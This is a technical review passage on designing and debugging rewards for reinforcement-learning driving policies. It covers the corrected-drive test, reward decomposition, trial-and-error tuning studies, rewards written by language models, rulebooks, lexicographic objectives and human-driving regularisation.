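Knox and colleagues propose a test for telling these causes apart. The engineer takes a drive that contains the fault, changes it as little as possible to remove the fault, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected drive has the higher return, the car is missing available reward, so the engineer should look at the training, the inputs or the simulator.

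Suppose a car straddles the lane marking on a bend because this shortens its path. It spends two seconds 1.5 metres off centre and reaches its goal after 80 steps. One obvious correction is to stay in the lane at the same speed, which exceeds the cornering comfort limit for one second and gets the car to its goal after 84 steps. Another is to stay in the lane and slow down for the bend, which gets it there after 90.

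The table scores all three drives with BehaviorBench's three-term simple reward and with its complex reward plus a red-light penalty, which has ten terms in total. The assumed discount factor is 0.99.

| | Straddles the marking | Stays in lane, same speed | Stays in lane, slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.448 | 0.430 | 0.405 |
| **Three-term total** | **0.448** | **0.430** | **0.405** |
| Comfort | 0 | −0.333 | 0 |
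| Lane centring | −0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ten-term total** | **0.440** | **0.097** | **0.405** |

(The other terms are zero or nearly the same in all three drives.)

With three terms, the bad drive scores 0.018 points higher than the better of the two corrected drives. Only the goal term differs, so the bad drive must score higher because the reward gives more for an early arrival and ignores lane position. A lane penalty that takes more than 0.018 points from the straddling car would fix the ranking.

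Under the ten-term reward, the bad drive also scores highest, but the apparent cause depends on which corrected drive it is compared with. The straddling car scores 0.343 points more than the corrected drive at the same speed, nearly all from the comfort term, which suggests that the comfort weight is too high. It scores only 0.035 more than the slower corrected drive, and the comfort term does not contribute directly to that difference. The slower drive is the better comparison because a car that had to stay in its lane would earn more by slowing down than by cornering hard.

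Removing the comfort term would not be enough, since the straddling car would still receive 0.010 more reward. The engineer could instead raise the lane-centring weight, but it would have to be nearly six times as high. If the comfort term were also removed, slightly more than doubling the weight would be enough. Each change also affects other manoeuvres. For example, a much higher lane-centring weight might discourage the car from moving over to pass a parked van. The number of pairs of terms that an engineer may have to balance against each other rises from three with three terms to 45 with ten.

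The test can wrongly rule out the reward as the cause of a fault that involves risk. If a car pulls into a tight gap and crashes, the same drive without the crash scores higher, but the reward may still favour taking such gaps if most attempts succeed and save time. Isele's reward did this for a gap that saved a second and caused a crash once in 300 attempts. For such faults, the engineer has to compare the average return from taking the gap with the average return from waiting.

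When the corrected drive scores higher, the simulator is sometimes the easiest cause to check. In one of CaRL's two main failures in CARLA, another car runs a red light at high speed and hits CaRL's car from behind, and CARLA counts the collision as CaRL's fault. In nuPlan, where replayed traffic can hit a stationary car, Jaeger and colleagues ignored collisions in training that happened while their own car was standing still.

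### Two faults in CaRL

Jaeger and colleagues had to repair two faults, only one of which came from the reward. That fault was aggressive driving, and it led them to add a survival bonus in nuPlan, where a scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner.

Suppose a car finishes its route in 10 seconds and crashes a second later. In the corrected drive, it takes 11 seconds and does not crash. The table gives the discounted return for each drive, assuming steady progress, a one-point penalty for the crash and no other faults.

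| Reward | Hurries, then crashes | Takes a second longer, no crash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| With survival bonus | 52.0 | 55.5 |

Under the original reward, the bad drive scores higher. The car loses only one point for a crash after it has finished its route, while arriving a second earlier gains it more than two points. To fix this, Jaeger and colleagues kept 40% of the original reward and added a bonus of 0.4 points for every step until the drive ends. The maximum stays at 100 points, but the car now also loses four seconds of bonus for the crash.

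The same reward formula needed no such bonus in CARLA. The loophole therefore came from combining the formula with nuPlan's fixed scene length, and an engineer who read only the formula could easily have missed it.

The second fault was that the car in CARLA would change lanes where the route planner indicated, even if another vehicle was alongside. Unlike Roach's reward, the CaRL reward does not enforce the planner's lanes. If the car waits for a gap instead of colliding, it keeps about nine points of future reward and loses little by the delay. Waiting therefore scores higher, so the cause had to be outside the reward.

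The cause was the planned route that Jaeger and colleagues had drawn on the car's input map. The car had probably learned to steer by this drawing and ignore the road and lane markings. One clue was that it never strayed from the route, which is also common in cars that learn by imitation and rely too heavily on their route input.

When the route was drawn only inside junctions, the measured rate of vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but wrong turns raised the rate of route deviations from zero to 0.30. The average share of the route completed fell from 94% to 63%. The same experiment also widened the car's view, so collisions may have fallen partly because the car saw fast traffic earlier. Much longer training later brought route completion back up to 82%.

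The short reward helped here because it had no rule about which lane to choose on a multi-lane road. With Roach's reward, both the reward and the drawing could have caused the fault, and removing only one might have changed nothing.

### Whether simple rewards are easier to diagnose

These examples support the claim that a short reward leaves fewer possible causes to check. But an engineer can make a long reward much easier to interpret by recording the total for each term separately, as in the table for the straddling car, which is called reward decomposition. A more elaborate version trains a separate estimate of future reward for each term. These estimates show the gain or loss predicted for each term when the car chose to brake or drive on. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) suggests studying whether such breakdowns help people design better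 rewards.

Decomposition works best when the reward is a sum. The CaRL reward is harder to decompose because it multiplies its factors. Suppose a step is worth 0.08 points, but two faults each halve the reward, leaving 0.02. Correcting either fault alone gains 0.02 points, but correcting both gains 0.06, so there is no single right way to divide the loss between them.

Overlapping reward terms cause a similar problem. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs. Both penalise damage to the car, so the log shows two losses for one event, and the combined penalty may be larger than the engineer intended. But neither penalty covers everything the other does, since the collision penalty also protects people and the repair penalty also discourages wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and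 animals, damage to other objects, and repair costs, then removing the last part because the repair penalty already covers it.

A short reward has the opposite weakness, because its log omits any fault that it does not score. In the three-term example, the log does not show that the car straddled the marking, so the engineer has to notice this by watching the drive or measuring lane position separately. An engineer can train a car on three terms and still log many other measurements. BehaviorBench, for instance, recorded how often its policies broke the comfort limits, even though its simple reward had no comfort term.

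No published study appears to have measured diagnosis directly, for example by timing how long engineers took to find the cause of faults in cars trained on short and long rewards. The closest evidence comes from Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags.

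Each participant received 15 pairs of video clips and was told which landing in each pair an expert preferred. After every change to the weights, participants saw the return of each clip, so they could check whether their reward gave the preferred landing a higher return. This resembles the corrected-drive test, except that the two clips in a pair may differ in many ways. Six participants also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well the reward's rankings match the expert's. With no ties, a reward that ranks 12 pairs correctly and 3 wrongly has a coefficient of (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

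Muslimani and colleagues then trained landers with the finished rewards. Landers trained on rewards from participants who had seen the coefficient hit the target in 63% of landings on average, compared with 20% for the others. The groups were very small, and the published average and standard error for the five people who had not seen the coefficient imply that one of them designed a reward that worked almost every time and the other four designed rewards that almost never worked.

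*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a similar benefit in an easier task, in which 11 participants chose between rewards instead of tuning weights. Their success at picking a reward that worked rose by 41% when they could see the coefficient. Both studies suggest that comparing pairs of examples helps people repair a reward, especially when they also see a summary of the results. But neither study required participants to explain a fault or compared short rewards with long ones.

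### Repair by trial and error

Engineers usually repair rewards less systematically. Eight of the teams that Knox and colleagues contacted described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

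A reward tuned by trial and error may work only in the setting where the engineer tuned it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often judge rewards after short training runs and then train the final car for longer, when the same reward may produce different driving. Trial and error can also make comparisons between learning algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm the engineer used while tuning.

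Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent must avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

They trained agents with 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed the training settings and ranked the versions again. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

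| What changed | Rewards compared | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

A reward that did well in one setting was thus hardly more likely than any other to do well in the next. The learning-rate result is cleaner evidence of this than the discount-factor result, because changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour earns the highest return. An example from driving is the Roach reward, which failed when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batches.

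Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and training settings for the same task. The participants tried about four rewards each. In the end, 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, even the best policy under that reward did worse than it should have.

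The most common mistake was to judge each situation separately and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the values looks sensible. This policy earns 0.3 points per step and avoids the risk of getting hungry and thirsty far from the water. Waiting at green lights under the Roach reward results from the same kind of mistake.

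Booth and colleagues report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was low, at 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode. Some gaps were far larger. With one of the algorithms, a participant's rejected reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps in total, compared with 1,031 for the final choice.

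The experiment also shows that a simple reward can mislead people, since one with only four numbers misled half of these participants. An even simpler reward, one point for every step without hunger, described the task exactly and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added guidance that the agent did not need.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Engineers may use it to tune shaping rewards if they keep these separate from the reward for the outcome they want. They may also change the main reward if watching the car drive teaches them something new about what good driving is, but not simply to make a particular algorithm perform well. CaRL's lane-centre penalty fits the second case, since Jaeger and colleagues had seen their car drive competently while ignoring the lanes.

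Readers often cannot check a published repair to a reward. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a drive. Readers need all four to calculate the returns for the corrected-drive test.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used them to design rewards for the racing game in which GT Sophy had beaten champion players. The instruction was only to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round of the search had five steps:

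1. A language model wrote ten reward functions in code, each a weighted sum of simpler terms.
2. A filter kept the five whose rankings best matched earlier judgments of good and bad driving.
3. The system trained one car with each of the five rewards.
4. A second model compared the cars in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked the best.
5. A person watched the winner and wrote comments, which went back to the first model together with the winning reward and a record of its values during training.

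After four rounds, the researchers trained a final car with the winning reward. They ran the whole search ten times. They also tested one version that wrote a single reward per round and another that replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

| Version | Final cars within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
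| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments mattered most for keeping the cars within the rules. Without them, most of the final cars spent too long touching other cars or driving off the track. The model that judged the driving agreed with human judges 74% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (79%), so it was not obviously the weak point. Both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are far weaker than current ones, so the human comments might matter less today.

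The filter, which works like the coefficient in the Lunar Lander study, probably contributed little. In a later test, it needed about 100 comparisons to predict which reward would produce the better car, and each search collected at most 40.

Like the manual process that worried Knox and colleagues, the search judged rewards under different training conditions from those of the final run. To save time, Ma and colleagues judged each reward after 300 epochs of training, then trained the final cars for 1,500. In the full version, all ten final cars still kept within the limits, so the longer training did not cause an obvious failure. But the experiment used one car, one track and one learning algorithm, so it does not show whether the rewards would work elsewhere, which is the question Booth and colleagues raised.

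The weights also remained a problem. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match the best one as closely as possible, the rewards became almost identical. The language model had mostly written the same terms with different weights, and it had chosen those weights without any special procedure. Tuning the weights better might therefore help more than adding new terms.

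*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for overtaking, merging and crossing junctions in CARLA. The models receive driving videos and a separate history for each reward term, so reward decomposition guides their changes. At each stage, they write several new rewards and choose training tasks to go with them. The system trains a policy on each combination, tests it on the hardest of its tasks, and continues from the best policy. If a proposed reward needs a quantity that the simulator's code does not yet provide, a person decides whether to add it.

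Peng and colleagues report better driving than earlier methods and good results with several learning algorithms. The loop can therefore be used with different algorithms, though these results don't show that a reward finished with one algorithm would work with another. The loop also makes the corrected-drive test harder to apply, because the reward changes from stage to stage and a fault in the final car may come from a version the system has since replaced. The engineer would have to keep every version of the reward and score both drives under each.

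Asking a model to judge its own results is also risky, because its mistakes can shape the next reward. Revolve-Auto, one of the systems in the CARLA comparison by Wasif and colleagues, uses a language model to write rewards and refines them using driving that the system has labelled itself. In the Gran Turismo experiment, the performance of the rewards tended to diverge from round to round when no person commented on the driving.

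## Specifying driving manners outside the reward sum

All the repairs so far have changed a reward's terms or their weights. Researchers have also tried to get comfortable, lawful or humanlike driving without adding terms, by ranking the objectives, checking the car's options while it drives, or training the car to stay close to human driving.

### What a weighted sum can trade away

In a weighted sum, enough added comfort can always offset some extra crash risk. BehaviorBench's complex reward deducts 0.05 points for each comfort limit the car exceeds at each step, and 4 points for a crash at 10 metres per second. Suppose a car approaches a junction where another vehicle might pull out. Braking firmly exceeds comfort limits 12 times and carries a 1% crash risk, while braking gently exceeds none and carries a 3% risk. Reaching the goal earns one point, and the table's figures are undiscounted.

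| | Crash risk | Comfort loss | Average return, crash penalty of 4 | Average return, crash penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes firmly | 1% | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.61 |
| Brakes gently | 3% | 0 | 0.85 | −2.03 |

With the original penalty, the car scores higher by braking gently, even though this triples the risk of a crash. With a penalty of 100, gentle braking scores lower, but it would score higher again if its crash risk were 1.5%. A larger penalty reduces the extra crash risk the car will accept for comfort, but never to zero.

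Under a strict ranking, the agent compares two options on safety first and considers comfort only if they are equally safe, so it cannot trade safety for comfort. Researchers call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises simple sums for encoding no priorities, but points out that a lexicographic order cannot handle two objectives of equal importance. It suggests rulebooks as a more flexible alternative.

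### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy specified its cars' behaviour. A rule assigns each possible outcome a number for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

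Censi and colleagues advise designers to think about what a car should do when it has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule assigns a violation score of 1 to any speeding, a car that has to speed briefly can't improve its score by slowing down again. If the rule instead counts the seconds above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps the score lower. For the same reason, they suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

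A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. In one of the paper's examples, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four possible paths, listed from shortest to longest:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays behind the obstacle | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: squeezes past within the lane | No | Yes | No |
| C: passes across the line | No | No | Yes |
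| D: passes across the line by a longer path | No | No | Yes |

Suppose avoiding a blockage ranks highest and a short path lowest. Path A is then the worst, and C is better than D. B is better than C if lane keeping outranks clearance, and worse if clearance ranks higher. The rulebook can leave the order of those two rules unspecified, and a regulator or manufacturer can settle it later. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses an existing preference, whereas a new term in a weighted sum can reverse any of them.

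Their planning tests for a Renault Zoe also show that changing the ranking can change how the car responds to an unavoidable collision. In one test, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that were its own fault ranked as worse than others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities involving safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

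Rulebooks still need some weights. When two rules have the same rank, a designer can combine them in a weighted sum. In another test, the choice of weight changed the car's path. A full rulebook would also be long. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, but the company estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

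*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turns 19 driving rules into formulas for a benchmark. It gives two examples of real cars breaking one rule to follow another. A Waymo car swerved almost into oncoming traffic to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in its path, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rulebook that ranks collisions above road position, and road position above comfort, allows the Waymo's manoeuvre and forbids the Tesla's.

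A rule's formula can matter as well as its rank. Suppose one car comes 50 cm too close to another vehicle once, and a second car comes 20 cm too close five times. The second car does better if the clearance rule counts only the worst moment, as it does by default in *ScenicRules*, but the first does better if the rule adds up all the violations, because its total is 50 cm and the second car's is 100 cm.

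### Why a ranking is hard to turn into a reward

A single number can preserve a ranking of rules if each rule's weight exceeds the sum of all the lower weights. With four pass-or-fail rules, the weights could be 8, 4, 2 and 1. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) builds a reward for planning in this way. Chang and colleagues use powers of two to grade drives, so the highest of 19 strictly ranked rules would have a weight of 262,144 and the lowest a weight of 1. If weights this far apart were used in a reward, large penalties would again make returns hard to predict.

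The ranking can also fail when outcomes are uncertain, because reinforcement learning maximises the average return. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a car that always keeps only the top rule scores 8. A car that always keeps the other three scores an average of 7 plus 8 times its chance of keeping the top rule, so it scores higher even if it breaks the top rule 87% of the time.

The alternative is to learn a separate estimate for each objective and apply the ranking when choosing an action. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) presented such algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and proved that they converge to policies that are best under a strict ranking.

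For driving, however, a strict ranking may be the wrong goal. A stationary car is usually slightly less likely to crash than a moving one. If safety always comes first, that small difference outweighs any amount of progress, and the best policy is to park. Estimation errors make this worse, because the car can also give up progress for a safety gain that doesn't exist.

Most practical methods therefore allow some leeway. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets a threshold for each objective and treats every action above it as equally good, so the next objective decides between them. Other methods let the car fall short of the best result by up to a fixed amount, such as arriving up to 20% later than the fastest trip. But *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that threshold methods based on Q-learning perform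 very poorly in most cases, because the values to be learned depend on more than the current situation.

### Learning with ranked objectives and a tolerance

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) ranks five objectives: safety (collisions and leaving the road), risk (near misses and small gaps), lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective, its network predicts the full range of returns an action might bring, because two actions with the same average return can carry very different risks of a bad outcome.

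To compare actions on one objective, the method constructs a hypothetical ideal action. The ideal's worst outcomes match the best of the available actions' worst outcomes, and the same holds for its middling and good outcomes. Each real action's score is its average distance from this ideal on a standardised scale. Two actions count as tied if their scores differ by no more than a set tolerance.

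The method then works down the ranking. At each objective, it discards any action that is clearly worse than another remaining action and keeps the rest for the next objective. At least one action always remains, and if several are left after the last objective, the car picks one at random.

In this invented example, three actions tie on risk and lane keeping, and the numbers are distances from the ideal:

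| Action | Safety | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Stop | 0 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the safety comparison eliminates keeping speed but leaves slowing down and stopping tied. The car then slows down because that makes more progress than stopping. With no tolerance, the car chooses to stop on safety alone and may never cross the junction. With a tolerance of 0.9, keeping speed would also pass the safety comparison.

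The tolerance therefore allows some of the trading between safety and progress that the ranking was meant to forbid. Any clear gain in progress outweighs a safety loss below 0.2, and a car that makes many decisions in a drive can accept such a loss each time. An engineer has to tune the tolerance much like a weight.

The ranking also affects training. When the network estimates future comfort, for example, it considers only the next actions left after the comparisons on higher-ranked objectives. Without this restriction, the estimate might be based on comfortable actions that the safety comparison would rule out.

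Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. Their main baselines were a network trained on a weighted sum of the same five objectives and an ensemble with five sets of estimates. Each result is an average over three training runs, tested at three junctions not used in training. Traffic density is given as a share of the maximum number of vehicles.

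| Method | Success, density 0.5 | Success, density 0.75 | Success, density 1 | Collisions, density 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7% | 51.3% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 70.4% | 53.2% | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 67.9% | 63.7% | 35.3% |

The ranking with the smaller tolerance did best at every density, and its results varied much less between runs than the weighted sum's. But with a tolerance of 0.4, the method did worse than the ensemble in the densest traffic, so most of its advantage there depended on the choice of tolerance. The baselines used only one set of weights, so a better-tuned sum might also have narrowed the gap.

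The published results do not include a tolerance of zero, so they don't show whether a strict ranking would have stopped the car, but another comparison gives a hint. When the car used the ranking (with a tolerance of 0.2) to choose actions but not in training, 2.6% to 4.5% of drives ended without the car succeeding, colliding or leaving the road, presumably because it got stuck. When training also used the ranking, almost no drives ended that way, but the collision rate was two to four percentage points higher. That is surprising for a method that puts safety first, though the difference may be due to chance.

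It is also unclear whether the method makes driving more comfortable, because Abouelazm and colleagues report improved rewards for safety, risk and lane keeping but do not report the reward for comfort, which ranks last. In dense traffic, the car still collides in a third of its drives, so it is far from driving competently.

### Checking manners while the car drives

Designers can also train a driving policy on a simple reward and check comfort and lane position at planning time. Distelzweig and colleagues built a planner this way for BehaviorBench, combining PDM-Closed with the policy they had trained on three reward terms.

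At each step, PDM-Closed scores its usual 15 proposals for following the lane. If at least one scores above zero, the car follows the best. If all score zero, because each leads to a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress, the learned policy takes over. The planner simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each, assuming that other vehicles keep their current velocity. It scores the results for collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort, lane alignment and lane centring, and carries out the action with the highest score.

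These are the results for the interactive scenes with IDM traffic. The scores for the learned policy and the hybrid are averages over three training runs, and their other figures come from one run.

| Planner | Score | Reached goal | At-fault collisions | Comfort | Lane alignment | Lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.11 | 25% | 1.7% | 91 | 96 | 96 |
| Learned policy | 45.08 | 80% | 4.0% | 28 | 69 | 63 |
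| Hybrid | 57.10 | 77% | 0.8% | 46 | 85 | 81 |

The hybrid reached its goal slightly less often than the learned policy but drove much better when it did. In the single run, the learned policy averaged about 60 points per completed drive and the hybrid about 77. This difference accounts for the whole gain in score. Some of the improvement comes from the steps that PDM-Closed controlled, because that planner drives smoothly and keeps to its lane. The hybrid scored higher than both of its parts in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic. The exception was cautious traffic in the interactive scenes, where the learned policy alone scored about one point more.

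The reward stayed simple only because the complexity moved to the scoring formula, whose weights somebody had to choose. BehaviorBench grades planners with the same formula, so the hybrid directly optimises the score it is tested on, as PDM-Closed does on nuPlan. The fall in collisions is better evidence of an improvement than its score, because preventing collisions matters whatever the weights.

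Moving the formula out of training lets an engineer change the weights without retraining the policy and see the score of each rejected action, which makes a bad choice easier to trace. The planner also only has to compare the actions of a policy that can already drive, whereas a training reward with the same terms would have to work for an untrained policy too.

However, the check can only choose among the eight actions it receives. If all of them are rough, the ride is rough, which may be why the hybrid's comfort score is still only 46. The check also depends on the planner's predictions. In the interactive scenes, scores gradually fell when the planner looked more than a second ahead, probably because its predictions did not account for other drivers' reactions to the car. The check also needs a fast simulator. nuPlan was too slow to simulate the actions, so there the hybrid used the policy's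 most likely action and scored 92.5, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed alone.

### Half an hour of human driving

Designers can use human driving to specify manners without writing a formula for them. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that rewards for reaching goals and avoiding collisions do not guarantee realistic driving, because a car can earn them by accelerating unnaturally or swerving sharply. Like *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, it keeps the reward simple and penalises the policy for departing from a model of human drivers.

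Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving. They used only the path of the Waymo car in each scene, with an expert human driver at the wheel, because the recordings of other vehicles are noisier and their drivers may be worse. They then froze this network and trained a new policy by self-play. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. PPO minimised

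loss = PPO loss + 0.075 × average of Σ h(a) × ln(h(a) / π(a))

Here h(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the human model and the policy, respectively, give to action a. The sum runs over all actions, and the average covers the situations the policy itself encounters. This measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose that, when approaching a junction, the human model slows down 70% of the time, keeps its speed 25% of the time and speeds up 5% of the time.

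| Policy | Slows down | Keeps speed | Speeds up | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| Almost never speeds up | 74% | 25.9% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
| Usually speeds up | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.11 |

The penalty is large when the policy neglects what people usually do, but small when it drops something they rarely do. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses the same form of penalty so that a policy keeps its humanlike habits but can still adapt to a new city. *SPACeR* swaps the two sets of probabilities, so its penalty falls mainly on actions that people would rarely take.

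Training took 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, and ran in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes alongside replays of human drivers. A clean finish means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Clean finish |
|---|---|---|---|
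| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Using half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the share of clean finishes hardly changed because the cars left the road more than twice as often. Part of that increase may be an artefact. When the researchers replayed the human drives using the policy's limited set of actions, the simulator counted 1.2% of them as leaving the road, so a car that drives like a person would probably have a similar rate.

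The remaining crashes were also much less severe. Without human data, about 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With human data, 2% did. Given the number of collisions in each case, such crashes fell from about 50 in 10,000 scenes to one.

The cars also drove more like people. Waymo's realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and the average distance a car was ahead of or behind the human driver along the route fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. Discounting encourages the cars to hurry, and the penalty partly corrects this without a speed term in the reward. The improvement needed self-play as well as the data, since the network that only imitated the 30 minutes of driving finished just 37% of scenes cleanly.

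Besides the small amount of human driving, the method used human data from 50,000 Waymo recordings, which supplied the scenes with their maps, starting positions and goals. With only 10 of those scenes and the same half hour of driving, at-fault collisions rose from 0.7% to 14%. The method therefore needs few demonstrations but many real situations for training.

No one has tested these policies with live human drivers. Replayed drivers cannot give way, hesitate or misread the car. In a set of 200 harder scenes, using half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed drivers, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM cars, which react but do not behave like people.

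### What demonstrations do not specify

A recording contains a driver's faults as well as the driver's skill. Training on the reward corrects faults that lead to collisions, departures from the road or missed goals. If the drivers often exceed the speed limit without these consequences, the reward does not discourage the habit and the penalty encourages it. Using only expert drivers reduces the problem, but selecting them requires a judgement about what good driving is.

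The demonstrations also don't show which habits matter, because the penalty depends on how often people do something in a given situation, not why they do it. Slowing down near a school and drifting slightly to the left of the lane count equally if they are equally consistent. Rare events are a further problem, since half an hour of ordinary driving may not include an emergency, and the human model then has to extrapolate what a person would do in one.

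Some driving habits depend on things the policy cannot observe. Its inputs in this experiment included lanes, road edges and other road users, but not traffic lights. In the recordings, people stop at some junctions and drive through others, and the inputs don't show why. The policy may learn to slow down at junctions in general, but it cannot learn to obey a red light, however much data it receives.

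Ranking the rules could limit the harm from bad or incomplete demonstrations. Censi and colleagues suggest using human data to learn details such as the usual distance from an obstacle, so that a car adapts to local habits, while keeping hand-written safety rules at the top of the rulebook. Local drivers could then teach the car how much room to leave when passing a parked van, but their example could not lead it to choose an avoidable collision.
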